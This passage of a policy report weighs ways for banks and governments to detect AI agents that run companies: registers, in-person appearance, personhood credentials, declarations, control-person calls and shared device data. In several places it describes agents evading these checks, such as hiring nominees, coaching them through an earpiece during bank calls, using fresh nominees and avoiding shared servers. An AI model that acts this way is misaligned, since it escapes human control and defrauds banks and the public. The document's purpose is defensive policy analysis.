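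*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises current protocols because they can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that links every AI system to one or more identified legal persons, and argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. This would make it harder for an escaped agent to trade openly. But companies are also legal persons, so the register has the same gap unless it also requires a human. An agent posing as a human customer also wouldn't need to register.

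KYA has plenty of commercial support because it would help lawful customers whose agents set off fraud alarms. Lev Brodsky of FinteqHub, a payments company, told Daly that current systems treat a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server as suspicious even when an agent is making it for its owner. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work in September on a common framework for recognising trusted agents, according to Gordon. The US standards agency NIST has also started an initiative on agent standards.

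Others are more cautious. UK Finance, the banking trade body, warned in its *Response to call for views* (2025) against issuing guidance too early, while liability and the required level of human oversight were still unclear. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry welcomed the HKMA's paper but that smaller banks could struggle to govern AI models. If the card networks decide which agents count as trusted, founders who write their own, such as those of a two-person firm, may also struggle to get a harmless agent approved.

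### A human who appears in person

Knobel fears that AI will leave companies with no human owner to identify under ownership rules, and proposes a simpler remedy in ACAMS Today. At least one human would have to appear in person when someone forms a company and whenever its ownership changes. This could happen at a police station or a bank. A country could also require that person to live there and have a licensed professional confirm that they are human. The professional would risk losing their licence for a false confirmation. Knobel would suspend remote company formation until people can reliably tell real video from fake.

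Requiring an in-person visit would stop an agent that has only forged images and a synthetic face. It would also help with two companies that own each other, because a living person would have to appear for them. If the Ohio founders sold their company, the buyer would have to appear, whereas now the bank may never ask about the sale because FinCEN has relaxed its rule on repeat ownership checks. But nobody would have to appear if a founder kept the shares and let an agent take over the decisions, because ownership wouldn't change.

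An agent could hire someone to go to the police station. Knobel concedes this, but replies that at least one human would then be involved. The proposal would make that person liable if the authorities could find nobody else, so its main value is giving them someone to punish. How well this deters nominees depends on whether they understand the risk, and workers on the RentAHuman marketplace may see the trip as an ordinary errand.

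Professionals would help only if the authorities supervised them. A lawyer who could be struck off might be more careful than the US firms in *Global Shell Games* that offered to set up companies without asking for identification.

Founders who live abroad would bear most of the burden. A software developer in Nairobi who wants a Delaware company would have to fly there and, if Delaware required a resident, pay a local person to act as a nominee. The rule could create legitimate demand for nominees, which would make dishonest ones harder to notice.

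Knobel's full proposal would also reverse current policy in much of the world. EU law requires member states to allow online formation for at least private limited companies, so they would probably have to amend that law before adopting the proposal. Estonia can register a company in under two hours. A narrower rule might require a visit only when a remote identity check gives an unclear result. This would spare most founders the visit, but it would depend on the software detecting a problem.

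### Proving that someone is human without a name

Adler and colleagues proposed a less intrusive proof in *Personhood credentials* (2024). A government or other issuer would confirm that someone is a real person and give them one digital credential. The person could then prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. The credential would produce a different pseudonym for each service, so services couldn't combine their records to track the person, and the issuer couldn't see where the credential was used. The idea works only if AI systems can't appear in person or break the cryptography.

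World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, was already issuing a credential of this kind to people who let it scan their irises. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop operating there after finding that it collected more biometric data than it needed. HKT's Agentic ID also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Unlike World's credential, it ties the agent to a person or business whose identity somebody has verified.

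An anonymous credential would add little at account opening. A bank must by law learn the names of a company's owners, and it learns more from a name than from proof that the owner is human. Anonymity could even hide a nominee, because someone who fronts companies at 20 banks gives the same name at each but would have 20 unrelated pseudonyms under the credential.

The credential could be more useful after the account is opened, for example if a bank asked for fresh proof that a human was present before it released a large payment. This would hinder an agent that had only a stolen password. But the owner can lend the credential or approve every request without reading it, so proof that a human was present would not establish that a human decided to pay. People who lack the necessary documents or a suitable phone could also be locked out.

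### A duty to declare that an agent runs the company

A government could instead require companies to tell their bank when an agent runs them. It would be better to ask who can change the agent's instructions, stop a payment and replace the signatory than to ask whether the company uses AI, since most companies could soon answer yes to that. If the owner couldn't name anyone, the bank would know that an AI controlled the company. Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company would work similarly, because the bank could tell from the company's legal form that an agent was in charge.

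A declaration would not stop a nominee who is already lying about who owns the company, because the nominee could lie on the declaration too. That lie might still help prosecutors later, as false statements to banks often do. A declaration would be most useful against absent owners, who currently break no law and have no reason to mention the agent. They would have to tell the truth or commit an offence.

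Declarations might also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the detector wrongly flagged half of the 50,000 companies that relied heavily on agents under human control. If 90% of those 50,000 declared their agents and the bank dealt with them separately, the detector would flag about 2,500 of them instead of 25,000. The bank would then need another way to check the declared companies, because an AI-controlled company could otherwise escape the detector by declaring its agent and falsely claiming that a nominee could stop it.

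Honest companies would declare an AI controller only if they could keep their accounts. The shell-company experiment suggests that a truthful answer might lead to refusal, in which case founders would quickly learn to give a different one. The US executive order on fair banking could help, since it calls for individual assessments of risk. But asking every company a new question would go against FinCEN's efforts to make ownership checks lighter, and its proposed rule of November 2026 doesn't include such a question.

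### Questions for the control person

Banks could also phone the control person from time to time, without waiting for an alert, and ask questions that only someone who runs the business could answer. If control had changed since the account opened, the call might be the bank's first chance to find out.

An agent has the company's records, so it could listen to the call and give a nominee the answers through an earpiece. The nominee might then sound better informed than a genuine founder who leaves the accounts to a bookkeeper. The bank could instead ask the control person to hold a small test payment, or to cut off the agent's access, while an employee watches the account.

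A nominee could also do that if the agent allowed it. The test would work better on absent owners, some of whom would find that they no longer had the passwords. It might also prompt owners who expect the call to keep a working way of stopping the agent.

The cost depends on how many companies the bank calls. At 15 minutes each, calling all one million companies once a year would take 250,000 hours, the work of about 150 full-time employees. Calling only the 50,000 that rely heavily on agents would take seven or eight employees. If a small account earns the bank $300 a year, the bank could afford one short call, but probably not an investigation after every bad answer.

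Regular calls with questions about payments would also cause problems for customers. Fraudsters often pretend to be from a bank, and these calls would make that easier, so the bank would do better to arrange the conversation through its app. Founders who are deaf or speak little English would need another way to answer. US policy is also moving towards fewer repeat checks and less attention to customers who look safe. Banks may still make these calls under their own risk procedures, but no rule gives them much reason to.

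### Sharing closures and device data

If banks shared the names of people behind closed accounts, including nominees, and details of the devices that customers used, they could detect when the same person or computer was behind companies at many banks. An agent would then gain much less from applying repeatedly, as the earlier calculation showed.

US law already permits some information sharing about suspected money laundering. Hong Kong has adopted a voluntary scheme, due to start in November 2025, that lets banks and law enforcement share account information, according to Regulation Asia's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority*. Neither was designed to find AI agents, and banks would have nothing to share about an absent owner with one company that raised no suspicion.

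Mistakes shared between banks would seriously harm honest companies. If three banks each wrongly refuse 1% of honest companies and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three refuse a given honest company is one in a million. If the other two instead copy the first bank's refusals, the chance is one in a hundred. The company may never learn which bank made the mistake. A shared blacklist could also turn one bank's prejudice into the general exclusion that the fair banking order was meant to prevent.

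Banks could limit the damage by sharing facts instead of conclusions. For example, a bank might report that the same device had opened nine accounts and let other banks decide what that meant. Cryptographic methods can let two banks find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Customers would still need a way to see and correct the information banks hold about them, which is difficult when the law requires banks to keep suspicious activity reports secret.

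Device data may become less informative as more companies use agents. Thousands of honest, unrelated customers of one agent provider could reach their banks from the same cloud servers and could therefore look connected. An agent that avoided shared servers and used a new nominee for each company would be harder to trace. As long as data sharing between banks is voluntary, the agent could also apply for accounts at banks that don't take part.
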